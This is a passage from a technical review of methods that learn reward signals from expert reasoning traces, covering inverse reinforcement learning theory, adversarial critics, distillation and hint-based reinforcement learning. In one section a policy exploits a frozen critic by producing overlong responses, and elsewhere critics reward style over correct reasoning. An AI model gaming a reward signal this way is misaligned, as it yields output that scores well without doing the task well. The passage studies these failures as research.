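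These results require an exact match and assume unlimited data. Skalse and Abate expect small mistakes about the discount or the results of actions to cause small errors in the ranking, but they did not analyse this. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much error such mistakes cause.

### Scores for single steps

A process reward has to score individual steps, and there is a further ambiguity at that level even if the expert fits the demonstrator model perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines a reward only up to a *potential*, which is an arbitrary number attached to each situation. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all the rewards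 that fit one noisily optimal expert. For text, it becomes

$$r_t = \lambda \log \pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + v(x, y_{<t}) - \gamma\, v(x, y_{\le t})$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's distribution over next tokens, $\lambda$ is the weight on variety, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $v$ is the potential, which can be any function of the text so far. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), each potential is subtracted at one token and added back at the next. If the potential is zero at the start and end of every trace, it has no effect on the total reward.

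The total score of a trace can therefore be well determined even when the scores of its steps are not. For example, if trace B has a total reward of 1, each of the following sets of step scores adds up to that total.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Every step is equally good |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Only the conclusion matters |
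| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | Step 2 is a serious mistake |

If the three versions differ only by potentials, they favour the same behaviour, although a model may learn faster from one than from another. But they are not equally useful for finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues use step scores to look for where reasoning first goes wrong, and the expert's behaviour alone doesn't determine that point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as different principles for choosing one reward from all those that fit. A learned process reward may therefore depend partly on which algorithm produced it.

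### Whether more experts would help

In robotics and economics, researchers can reduce the ambiguity by watching experts who want the same thing in different environments. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for two experts. Each expert's behaviour gives an equation for the reward that includes an unknown potential. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations for the two potentials. If the environments differ enough that these equations have only one solution, up to a constant, the reward is also determined up to a constant.

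This doesn't work for people who are writing text. Adding a token has the same effect for everyone, so if two experts also discount later rewards equally, their equations are the same and the second expert adds no new constraint on the reward. Collecting solutions from a thousand mathematicians would reduce random error but would not remove the ambiguity in the step scores.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a single constant if some part of the situation, such as the weather or the stock market, changes independently of anything the expert does. The question a trace answers is a simple case, since nothing the expert writes can change it. The learner therefore can't tell whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. This is harmless when training compares only traces that answer the same question.

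Researchers can better separate quality from the effort of writing if they can change that effort. Suppose the expert from the three-trace example dictates some solutions, and dictating a step takes a quarter as much effort as writing it. The expert's choices put B ahead of A by 1.6 when writing but by only 0.4 when dictating. Since B is 8 steps shorter, the drop of 1.2 would be explained if dictation saves 0.15 per step. The effort of writing must then count for 0.2 per step, which accounts for B's full lead of 1.6, so A and B must be equally good. This calculation assumes that dictation takes exactly a quarter as much effort and that the expert has the same standard of quality in both cases, but these assumptions may be easier to check than one about the effort of writing itself.

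Solvers with different skills but the same standards could also help. If ideas are treated as actions, each solver works in a different environment, because the same idea leads to different results for different solvers. Researchers would have to know how often each solver succeeds with each idea, which is a demanding requirement. They might not need to identify the reward completely, since Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition under which two experts' behaviour is enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment.

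The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave a reward ambiguous, and that this ambiguity can cause failures in another environment. In its example, teaching in the other environment instead produces a reward that works in both. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner choose which environment to observe next, because expert demonstrations are expensive, and their method needed significantly fewer of them. Researchers studying written reasoning might similarly ask an expert to redo the few problems where a change in conditions would be most informative, instead of collecting more ordinary solutions.

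### Showing and doing

Experts usually write solutions to explain them, whereas the noisily rational model describes somebody who is just doing a task. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, tested whether this difference matters. Sixty people played for points on a grid of coloured tiles, and all of them knew which colours were safe and which lost points. One group simply played, while the other knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid.

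The people who were showing how to do the task took detours through several safe colours. They also walked back and forth over safe tiles, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the tiles' true values better from the people who were showing, even though it modelled everyone as just doing the task.

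Teaching can therefore make demonstrations more useful. But these teachers helped by adding behaviour that would otherwise have been pointless, while experts who write for readers often leave out steps they took. Ho and colleagues' participants also knew what the learner needed to find out. A mathematician who publishes a proof is trying to convince others that a result is true, not to show which habits of thought deserve a reward.

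A learner could try to allow for teaching, but it might be wrong about whether the expert is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to assume teaching when there is none or to miss it when there is. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a *literal* person, who is just walking, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a *pedagogic* person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed.

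Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, its belief that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The robot therefore concludes too little when it takes a teacher to be literal, and it can become confident of something false when it takes a literal person to be a teacher.

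Milli and Dragan proved that literal interpretation is the safer choice in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. When they tested this on the data from the tile game, the literal robot did better even with people who had been asked to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason was that people varied, and the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those asked to teach.

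The same reasoning applies to a missing check in a written solution. A learner that treats the expert as a deliberate teacher would conclude that the check is worthless, since a teacher would have included anything valuable. A literal learner would draw a weaker conclusion, but it would still be wrong if the expert had made the check and left it out for the reader's sake. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a teacher's behaviour helps the literal learner at least as much as ordinary behaviour would, whereas a text written for another expert may well help a language model less than a record of the expert at work.

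The intended audience matters because, according to Ho, Cushman and colleagues, a demonstration can communicate more than the action itself only if the actor and the observer both understand that the actor means it to. Explanations in words may be especially sensitive to differences between the person explaining and the audience. *Show or Tell?* reports that when teacher and learner did not perceive the same things, teaching in language suffered more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. The experiment varied what people perceived, not what they knew, but experts and language models differ in both.

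Milli and Dragan also warn against judging a demonstrator model by how well it predicts behaviour. They construct a case in which the better predictor of demonstrations is worse at inferring the reward. This can happen when it predicts more accurately only where the demonstrator's purpose was already obvious, and less accurately where the purpose is ambiguous. A learner might likewise become very good at predicting an expert's stock phrases without getting any better at telling why the expert left out a step.

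### Learning from a different body

Robots that learn from people face a similar problem because their bodies are different from ours. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person would probably scoop them all up at once, but a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. A reward for copying the person's movements would penalise the gripper for using the only method it has.

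Zakka and colleagues based the reward on progress towards the result instead. They trained a neural network on videos of different agents doing the same task, without labelling which moments corresponded. The network learned to give similar representations to frames from similar stages of the task, such as those with two objects in place. They averaged the representations of the final frames and rewarded a new agent for getting closer to that average. In simulation, the reward worked even for agents with bodies that were not in the training videos.

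Roughly speaking, an expert can take a large step that a language model can't, so the model should be free to take several smaller ones. In the base-$b$ problem, a reward for showing that $b+7$ divides 56 would apply to any valid derivation, including a 12-step one that no expert would bother to write.

The analogy between putting pens in a cup and expert reasoning fails in three ways. Anyone can see when the pens are in the cup, but process rewards are most needed in fields where nobody can easily tell whether the final answer is right. The videos also end in similar frames, whereas different legal questions have answers that don't resemble each other. Finally, moving the pens in an unusual way does no harm if they end up in the cup, but a reward for reasoning should depend partly on how the answer was reached.

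The videos record every stage between the start and the finish, whether or not the person thinks it is worth showing. If a pen is on the table in one frame and in the cup later on, the frames in between show how it got there. An expert's written solution includes only the stages that the expert chose to write down. A learner can match a model's progress against those stages, but it has nothing to match where the expert skipped ahead, which is where a less skilled writer needs the most guidance.

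## Does a reward learned from expert traces measure good reasoning or human style?

Researchers who infer rewards from reasoning traces rarely state how the expert chose each step. They usually train a *critic*, a classifier that distinguishes preferred traces from others, and use its score as the reward. If the expert's traces are the only preferred ones, the critic can succeed by recognising the author, and style often identifies the author more reliably than reasoning quality does. Two of the three methods described below limit this problem by checking final answers, which makes them hard to use in fields without a verifier. Most of the "experts" in the experiments were language models rather than humans.

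### What the critic's score measures

Suppose a developer shows a critic equal numbers of expert traces and policy traces. The critic outputs $D(y)$, its estimate of the probability that the expert wrote trace $y$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log (1 - D(y))\big]$$

where $p_E$ is the expert's distribution over traces. For a given question, each trace contributes $p_E(y) \log D(y) + \pi(y) \log(1 - D(y))$ to this total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $D(y) = p_E(y) / (p_E(y) + \pi(y))$. The usual reward is the log-odds of this estimate:

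$$R(x,y) = \log \frac{D(y)}{1 - D(y)} = \log p_E(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The best possible critic therefore scores a trace by how much more probable it is under the expert than under the policy. Sound reasoning raises the score only if the expert produces it more often than the policy does, and the same is true of any verbal habit. In the pharmacist example, the policy checks kidney function in two traces out of ten, so the check adds $\log(1/0.2)$, or about 1.6. If the policy writes "renal fn" in one trace out of a thousand, the abbreviation adds about 6.9.

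The log-probability of a trace is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small differences in style add up. If style makes each token in a 200-token trace 1.35 times as probable under the expert as under the policy, it adds 0.3 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) per token, or 60 in all. Suppose also that a certain arithmetic error is about 150 times rarer in the expert's traces than in the policy's, which subtracts 5 nats from a trace containing it. If the policy's own style counts as zero, the scores are as follows.

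| Trace | Style | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, valid | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Human-written, flawed | 60 | −5 | 55 |
| Model-written, valid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-written, flawed | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The flawed human trace scores 55 more than the valid model-written one. The valid trace would score higher only if style added less than 0.025 nats per token. These numbers are invented, but style can affect nearly every token, while an error may affect only a few.

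This problem affects reinforcement learning less than the table suggests, because reinforcement learning compares the policy's traces only with each other. Among traces in the same style, a valid one still scores 5 more than a flawed one. However, the policy's style varies between samples, and just 17 tokens in the expert's style would add 5.1 to a flawed trace's score, putting it above a valid trace without them. Adopting the expert's style also raises the reward much more than avoiding the error does, so training will tend to change the style first.

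In theory, the critic would then use errors to tell the two sources apart, because their style would no longer differ. But by that point the policy would be writing like a human expert and skipping steps as experts do.

### Sources that are too easy to tell apart

Once a critic can reliably tell who wrote each trace, learning anything else barely reduces its loss. In the example, a critic that had learned only about style would already be almost perfect, so it would gain little from learning to spot arithmetic errors. A real critic may need only one reliable cue, such as a phrase the policy uses to open every answer. It would then give all the policy's traces nearly the same low score. Many training methods subtract the average score of a group of traces and divide by the standard deviation, which would turn the tiny differences between these scores into full-sized rewards even if they were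 noise.

This problem can arise even when language models write both sets of responses. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's chat responses. Their critic learned to score GPT-5-Chat's response to a prompt higher than the small model's. The best possible critic of this kind has the same log-ratio score, apart from a constant for each prompt. Before using the critic as a reward, they fine-tuned the small model on GPT-5-Chat's responses for one pass through the data. Without this step, Qwen2.5-7B's score from a GPT-4o judge fell from 50.8 to 49.7, while fine-tuning alone gave 49.2. They attribute the drop to the critic telling the two models apart too easily early in training.

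With a human expert, the equivalent first step would be to fine-tune the policy on human solutions. That step helped little in several of the experiments described earlier.

A critic can also fail if researchers stop updating it. Chi and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed version of the small model and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps, the small model began to exploit the critic, and its responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged about 330. The log-ratio formula suggests a reason. The critic learns from two sources, so its score for text that neither would write is a guess. When the researchers kept updating the critic, they saw no exploitation over thousands of steps.

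Updating also has a drawback, because the reward is no longer a fixed standard. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the reward depends explicitly on which of the student model's responses serve as negative examples. Suppose an expert makes a sign error in one trace out of 1,500 and the policy makes it in one out of ten. The penalty for the error is then 5. If the policy improves to one in a hundred, the penalty falls to 2.7, although the error is just as serious.

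### How R-AIRL labels traces

R-AIRL, the method that Fanconi and colleagues developed, changes what the critic has to distinguish. Training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight traces for each question.
2. Software compares the final answer of each trace with the expert's. Traces that agree become positive examples, along with the expert's own trace, and traces that disagree become negative examples.
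3. Corrupted versions of the expert's trace also become negative examples. For GSM8K, the corruptions flip arithmetic signs, change numbers slightly, or swap the final answer with an earlier number. For the other two datasets, ChatGPT-5.2 writes plausible reasoning that leads to the wrong options.
4. The critic trains on both sets. It is a language model modified to output one number per token, and it gets three updates for every update of the policy.
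5. The critic's log-odds at each token become that token's reward, within fixed limits. In other variants, the critic gives one score per step ("interval") or one per trace ("sparse").
6. Training makes the policy's higher-scoring choices more probable.

The critic trains for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn from it. It also trains on examples from the 50 most recent batches, not just the policy's latest outputs.

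Steps 2 and 3 put both human-written and policy traces among the positive and negative examples, since corrupted expert traces are negative and policy traces can be right or wrong. The balance is still imperfect. Suppose there is one expert trace, one corrupted copy of it, and eight policy traces, of which one is right. Half of the positive examples are then human-written but only one in eight of the negative ones is, so human style still counts in a trace's favour. If seven of the eight policy traces are right, the proportions are reversed and human style counts against a trace. In both cases, the log-ratio formula gives a style effect of about 2 nats, far less than the 60 in the earlier example.

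These labels also change what the score means. For the policy's traces, the critic now learns to predict whether a trace reaches the expert's answer. A trace that reaches it through faulty reasoning is a positive example, and Uesato and colleagues found that such traces were common enough to matter even in school arithmetic. The expert's steps still affect the critic through the expert traces and their corrupted copies, but much of what the critic learns comes from the final answers.

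Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with different versions of the labels to test their effect. The last column shows how often a correct trace scored higher than an incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance.

| Positive and negative examples | Policy's accuracy | Correct trace scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Expert traces against policy traces | 31% | 62% |
| Policy traces with the expert's answer also positive | 56% | 77% |
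| The same, with all three kinds of corrupted trace as negatives | 56% | 85% |

With plain labels, the critic was only slightly better than chance at recognising correct traces, and the policy trained on its scores did much worse. The correlation between the critic's scores and correctness rose from 0.18 with plain labels to 0.54 with all the corruptions, while the correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The corruptions made the critic better at ranking traces but did not make the policy more accurate.

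This experiment used only one small model. An earlier version of the paper reports results more favourable to labels based on authorship. Apart from corrupted traces, its critic learned only to distinguish expert traces from the policy's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the critic's score still correlated more strongly with correctness (0.27) than with any measure of formatting. But those measures cover features such as tags and layout, and a critic that ignores tags may still reward an expert's brevity or phrasing.

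### R-AIRL's results

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, and in seven of the nine combinations the best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning on the expert traces. The gains were clearest on GSM8K, the only one of the three datasets with human-written traces.

| Model, tested on GSM8K | Fine-tuned | One score per trace | One per step | One per token | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
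| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

All three models did best with one score for the whole trace, which is not a process reward. Of the nine combinations, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven with one score per trace, six with one per step and four with one per token. The researchers describe a tradeoff between stability and detail, and say training can collapse when every token has its own reward.

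The other two datasets are MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and MedReason, which uses questions from medical exams. R-AIRL's gains on these were at most 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals, and on both datasets Llama did better with fine-tuning than with R-AIRL.

Fine-tuning may also be an easy baseline to beat on GSM8K. The paper's tables don't give the models' accuracy before training, so they don't show whether R-AIRL improved the models or mainly avoided harm from copying human solutions. A rough comparison with another study gives some reason to suspect harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 69% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning in the study by Chandra and colleagues, which used different prompts and settings, while the 7B model in this study scored only 70.1% after fine-tuning on human solutions. In the earlier version of the paper, Llama-3.1-8B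 was more accurate after R-AIRL training than before it.

The last column of the table is harder to explain away. R-AIRL already compares the policy's answers with the expert's, and using that comparison directly as an outcome reward gave higher accuracy in all nine combinations, by one to five points. Comparing two final answers is a form of verification, so both methods rely on it, although Fanconi and colleagues classify R-AIRL as learning only from demonstrations and the outcome reward as needing an external verifier. Comparing two legal opinions would be equally difficult in either method.

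The critic can still be useful after training. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 traces gave better results than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings (three models, three datasets and three levels of detail), but random choice is a weak baseline. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, taking the most common answer among the 16 traces, which needs no critic, did better than the critic's choice in 13 of 18 settings. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores improved on a plain vote in 15 of the 18, by up to 2.2 points, so the scores add some information. All these figures concern final answers, and voting works only where software can recognise that two answers are the same.

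A critic that ranks traces well may still train a policy poorly. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the per-token critic separated correct from incorrect traces slightly better than the per-trace critic (71% against 70%), but the policy trained with it scored 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the policy trained with the per-trace critic. Ranking only requires the critic to score finished traces, whereas training keeps changing the policy to produce text that scores higher.

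The scores for single tokens also located errors better than chance. In a GSM8K example from the earlier version of the paper, the score drops sharply at the first wrong step and stays mostly negative afterwards. This is some evidence of a process reward, since step scores inferred from behaviour alone could have been low at almost any step. The corrupted traces probably help, because when a copy differs from the original in a single number, the critic has little else to distinguish them by. This trains the critic to find wrong numbers, but it may not help it detect that a trace omits a check of the patient's kidney function.

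### Language models in the role of the expert

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, having it write four traces for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. They point out that their method could also learn from humans, since it needs only the expert's traces, but they didn't test this.

Their critic has a slightly different target. They prove that their objective is equivalent to training a classifier of the form

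$$D(y) = \frac{\exp(R(x,y))/z}{\exp(R(x,y))/z + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $z$ is a normalising constant. The best classifier still has $D = p_E/(p_E + \pi)$, so $R$ must equal $\log p_E(y \mid x)$ plus a constant. The policy's own probabilities drop out of the reward, which makes it less of a moving target than the log-ratio. But the expert's style remains, because a valid trace in an unfamiliar style is still improbable under the expert.

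An answer check again limits the effect of style. Wu and colleagues treat the policy's correct traces as additional expert data and use only its failures as negative examples. They also give the policy an outcome reward, weighted 10 or 20 times as heavily as the critic's score. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 30.5% |
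| Copying Claude's traces | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Outcome reward alone | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 41.6% |
| rePIRL, without the policy's correct traces as expert data | 31.7% | – |

Without the relabelled traces, the critic added nothing to the outcome reward on average. This fits the result of the R-AIRL experiment with plain labels, but the evidence is weak. Most of the gap between 31.7% and 33.5% comes from one test with 30 problems, on which the full method solved three and the other two versions each solved one. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking the model's most likely one, rePIRL's lead over the outcome reward was 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.2 for Qwen3-4B.

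Other experiments suggest that the critic had learned something useful about reasoning. Wu and colleagues froze a critic and used it to train a new copy of Qwen3-4B on the MATH problems without checking any answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with an outcome reward. On problems that the untrained model couldn't solve, it also improved early in training, when the policy trained with the outcome reward barely improved. However, the critic had learned from traces sorted by an answer check, and the researchers had to penalize badly formatted output to keep the policy from exploiting the critic.

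Chi and colleagues' distillation method has no comparable safeguard. Its critic is trained only on which model wrote each response, and the researchers say the trained models pick up GPT-5-Chat's "global stylistic characteristics". In chat this may be a benefit, since users care about tone and layout. In almost all the human evaluations, annotators preferred the trained model's response more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. But neither these evaluations nor the scores from GPT-4o separate better reasoning from a more appealing style. For example, training also lengthened Qwen2.5-14B's responses on the main chat test, from an average of 322 tokens to 439, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat.

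Related work also focuses on model teachers. *SODA* (2026), a later variant, describes the typical case as learning from a commercial model such as GPT-5 or Claude when only its text is available. The method of Cai and colleagues differs in that it works from experts' finished answers instead of their written reasoning.

### How much of the evidence concerns human experts

The only human reasoning in these three methods is in GSM8K, whose solutions are short pieces of school arithmetic. They take no specialist knowledge to write, and they involve few of the professional habits and unstated decisions that make an expert's text hard to interpret. The label comparison is the most direct evidence about human traces, and it suggests that a critic trained only to recognise them makes a poor reward. The full method's results on GSM8K show that better labels can fix much of this problem when software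 can check the answer to every question.

The experiments with model experts are less informative about this question. Claude, GPT-5-Chat and the Qwen models all write fluent, explicit prose for users, so a critic probably has fewer cues to tell them apart than to tell any of them from a surgeon's notes. If authorship is already a problem between two language models, it is probably a bigger one with human experts. This is an inference, and a direct test would have the same critic score valid and flawed traces from both humans and models.

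It is also unclear how to extend the answer check to the fields where expert traces are most needed. Suppose a lawyer's memo concludes that a contract is probably enforceable, and the policy's memo agrees. R-AIRL would label the policy's memo a positive example even if it relied on a precedent that a higher court had overturned. If the policy's memo instead concluded that the contract was probably unenforceable, R-AIRL would label it a negative example, although another competent lawyer might have written it. Because there are only a few possible conclusions, agreement is weak evidence of good reasoning, and someone would have to read the memos to label them properly.

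## Can expert solutions be rewritten in the model's own terms without losing what the expert knew?

A rewritten solution can keep every step an expert wrote down but can't recover the steps the expert left out. The model has to supply those itself, when it already has the expert's conclusion. Training with expert solutions in this way has improved models on hard mathematics, but audits of one popular method suggest that much of its benefit doesn't depend on the solution.

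Chandra and colleagues had a model reword human solutions without changing the logical steps. Other methods change more. In some, the model reads the expert's solution, writes its own full trace and then trains on that trace. In others, the model attempts the problem itself, and the solution serves as a hint or as private information for a teacher. Either way, the expert's text is a *reference solution*, meaning that the model can see it during training but not in use.

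### Writing with the solution in view

Mendes and colleagues' method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), starts with two copies of the same model. The student copy gets only the problem, while the teacher copy also gets the expert's solution, with instructions to solve the problem as if for the first time, take no shortcuts and never mention the solution.

For an ordinary model, it is enough to let the teacher write the trace. Models with extensive reasoning training did this badly, because they kept citing the solution and rarely corrected themselves. For these models, the two copies write the trace together:

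1. The student proposes the next token.
2. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 80%, it goes into the trace.
3. Otherwise, the teacher draws a token of its own.

This threshold leaves the student very little influence. At most one token can have a probability of 80% at each step, so when the teacher gives two continuations similar probabilities, the teacher alone determines which one is used. The student can only make the teacher's near-certain tokens slightly more frequent. In the base-$b$ problem, after "$9(b+7) - 56$", the teacher will almost certainly write the 9, even if the student would have written something else.

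Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per problem, so the researchers cut the models' traces off after 256 tokens. They judged this enough to cover the method of the solution, but in an olympiad proof 256 tokens is a couple of paragraphs.

Because the teacher knows the result, it sometimes forces a step to reach it. In one example, the model derives a value with an irrational part and simply ignores that part to get the right answer. Mendes and colleagues call such steps *rationalization shortcuts*. To discourage them, they use a third copy of the model that sees only the final answer and the numbers a program has extracted from the expert's solution. For the base-$b$ problem, it would see the answer 70 and the numbers 9, 7, 56, 28, 21 and 49. With so little to go on, this copy tends to jump from one number to the next. At each token of the trace, training then minimizes

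$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{full}}) \;-\; \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{numbers}})$$

where $\pi$ is the student's distribution over the next token, $\pi_{\text{full}}$ is the teacher's and $\pi_{\text{numbers}}$ is the third copy's. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the copy that jumps. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1.

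Solving for the best $\pi$ at a single token shows how strong the push is:

$$\pi \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{full}}}{\pi_{\text{numbers}}^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the teacher assigns two tokens equal probability, but the third copy makes one of them ten times as likely as the other. The formula makes that token only about 23% less likely than the other, so the penalty is mild. It also applies only to steps the third copy would favour. It does not penalise a wordy but mistaken explanation, because a copy that jumps between numbers would be unlikely to write one.

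### Results from a few hundred solutions

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions came from a community website and often included several approaches to the same problem. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right.

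| Training | AIME 2024–25: one attempt | 128 attempts | BeyondAIME: one attempt | 128 attempts | IMO-AnswerBench: one attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 51.7% | 4.1% | 41.0% | 6.8% | 33.5% |
| DAIL | 8.8% | 63.3% | 4.3% | 46.0% | 6.4% | 37.8% |
| Outcome reward, same problems | 9.0% | 53.3% | 4.2% | 40.0% | 7.7% | 32.8% |
| Outcome reward with hints, same problems | 11.0% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 30.8% |
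| Outcome reward, over 40,000 other problems | 12.0% | 41.7% | 4.9% | 27.0% | 7.7% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions made the model worse, and so did fine-tuning on explanations that the model wrote after seeing only the final answer. The rewritten solutions must therefore have contained something useful that the model could not learn from the human text or the final answer alone.

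With 128 attempts per problem, DAIL solved seven more of the 60 AIME problems than before, five more of the 100 in BeyondAIME and about 17 more of the 400 in IMO-AnswerBench. But single attempts were no more accurate. A user would have to pick the right answer out of 128, which normally takes a verifier, so the gain doesn't help a patient or client who needs the first answer to be right.

Most of the gain came from the teacher, not the penalty on shortcuts. Pass@128 on BeyondAIME was 44% without the penalty, so the penalty accounts for two of the five additional problems.

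DAIL can also train on problems whose answers no program can check. The researchers used 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team, to train two Qwen3 reasoning models. The trained models matched the original models' pass@128 with about half as many tokens. The tests scored only final answers, so they don't show whether the models' proofs improved.

How well the method works also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weak at mathematics, stayed at 24% on BeyondAIME with 128 attempts. A Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 45% to 57%.

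Mendes and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the fields where expert writing matters most. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,529 healthcare questions, showing the teacher both an expert's answer and the rubric for grading it. The overall score from a language-model grader stayed at 0.16, while context awareness rose from 0.00 to 0.09 and instruction following fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

### Hints that training later withdraws

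Reinforcement learning can use an expert's solution without training on any text the expert influenced directly. It needs groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is mixed with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, less than 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If a hint raises its success rate to one half, more than 99% of groups contain both. A hint that reveals the whole solution is no use, because every attempt then succeeds.

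In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own hints. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model reads the reference solution, turns it into a short plan, and tries again with the plan in its prompt. If it still fails, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level. Training uses an outcome reward, and the model gets no hints after training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

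| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| Outcome reward, no hints | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| Outcome reward, hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| Outcome reward, the model's own hints | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference solutions, so these results are not direct evidence about human experts. Training the model to copy the solutions seriously hurt its performance, while using them as a source of hints helped slightly. The gains over reinforcement learning without hints were only one or two points, and the score reported for each method came from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions.

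Hints create a mismatch, because the model practises with help that it won't have later. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for this by multiplying the update from each attempt $y$ by a weight:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, \text{hint})}$$

The weight is close to 1 if the model would have written much the same attempt without the hint, and close to 0 if it would not have. One of their examples is a proof that the dot product of two vectors is no larger than the product of their lengths. If the hint is only to consider $\|a-b\|^2 \ge 0$, and the model works out the rest, the attempt gets nearly full credit. If the hint contains the whole proof and the model repeats it, the attempt gets almost none.

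Suppose the success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average weight is $p/q$ for successful attempts and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for failed ones. On a set of hard problems, they found that showing the model a full solution raised its success rate from 9.1% to 79.0%. At those rates, successes would keep about 12% of their credit on average, and failures would count more than four times as much as usual. The method scored 3.9 points higher on average than reinforcement learning without hints. For models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, hints helped only when corrected, and uncorrected hints did worse than no hints.

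Ignoring the hint when computing the update doesn't work. When Liao and colleagues generated attempts with the hint but computed the update as if there had been none, without applying a weight, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%.

The weight is a drawback when the aim is to learn what an expert knows, because it removes the most credit from successes the model could hardly have reached alone, where the expert contributed most. Both methods also need a verifier to check every attempt.

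### A teacher that has read the solution

*On-policy self-distillation* does not use an answer check. The student attempts the problem without seeing the reference solution. A frozen copy of the same model, with the solution in its prompt, then computes its own probabilities for each next token in the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards this teacher's. Because the teacher provides feedback on every token, it acts much like a process reward, and it could in principle do so in law or medicine.

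In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested whether the student learns from the solution. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,950 mathematics problems, changing only what the teacher was given, and evaluated it on AIME 2024.

| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solution supplied with the problem | 61.1% |
| Final answer only | 66.7% |
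| Abstract hint | 31.1% |
| Reasoning trace from Qwen3-8B | 69.4% |
| Reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |

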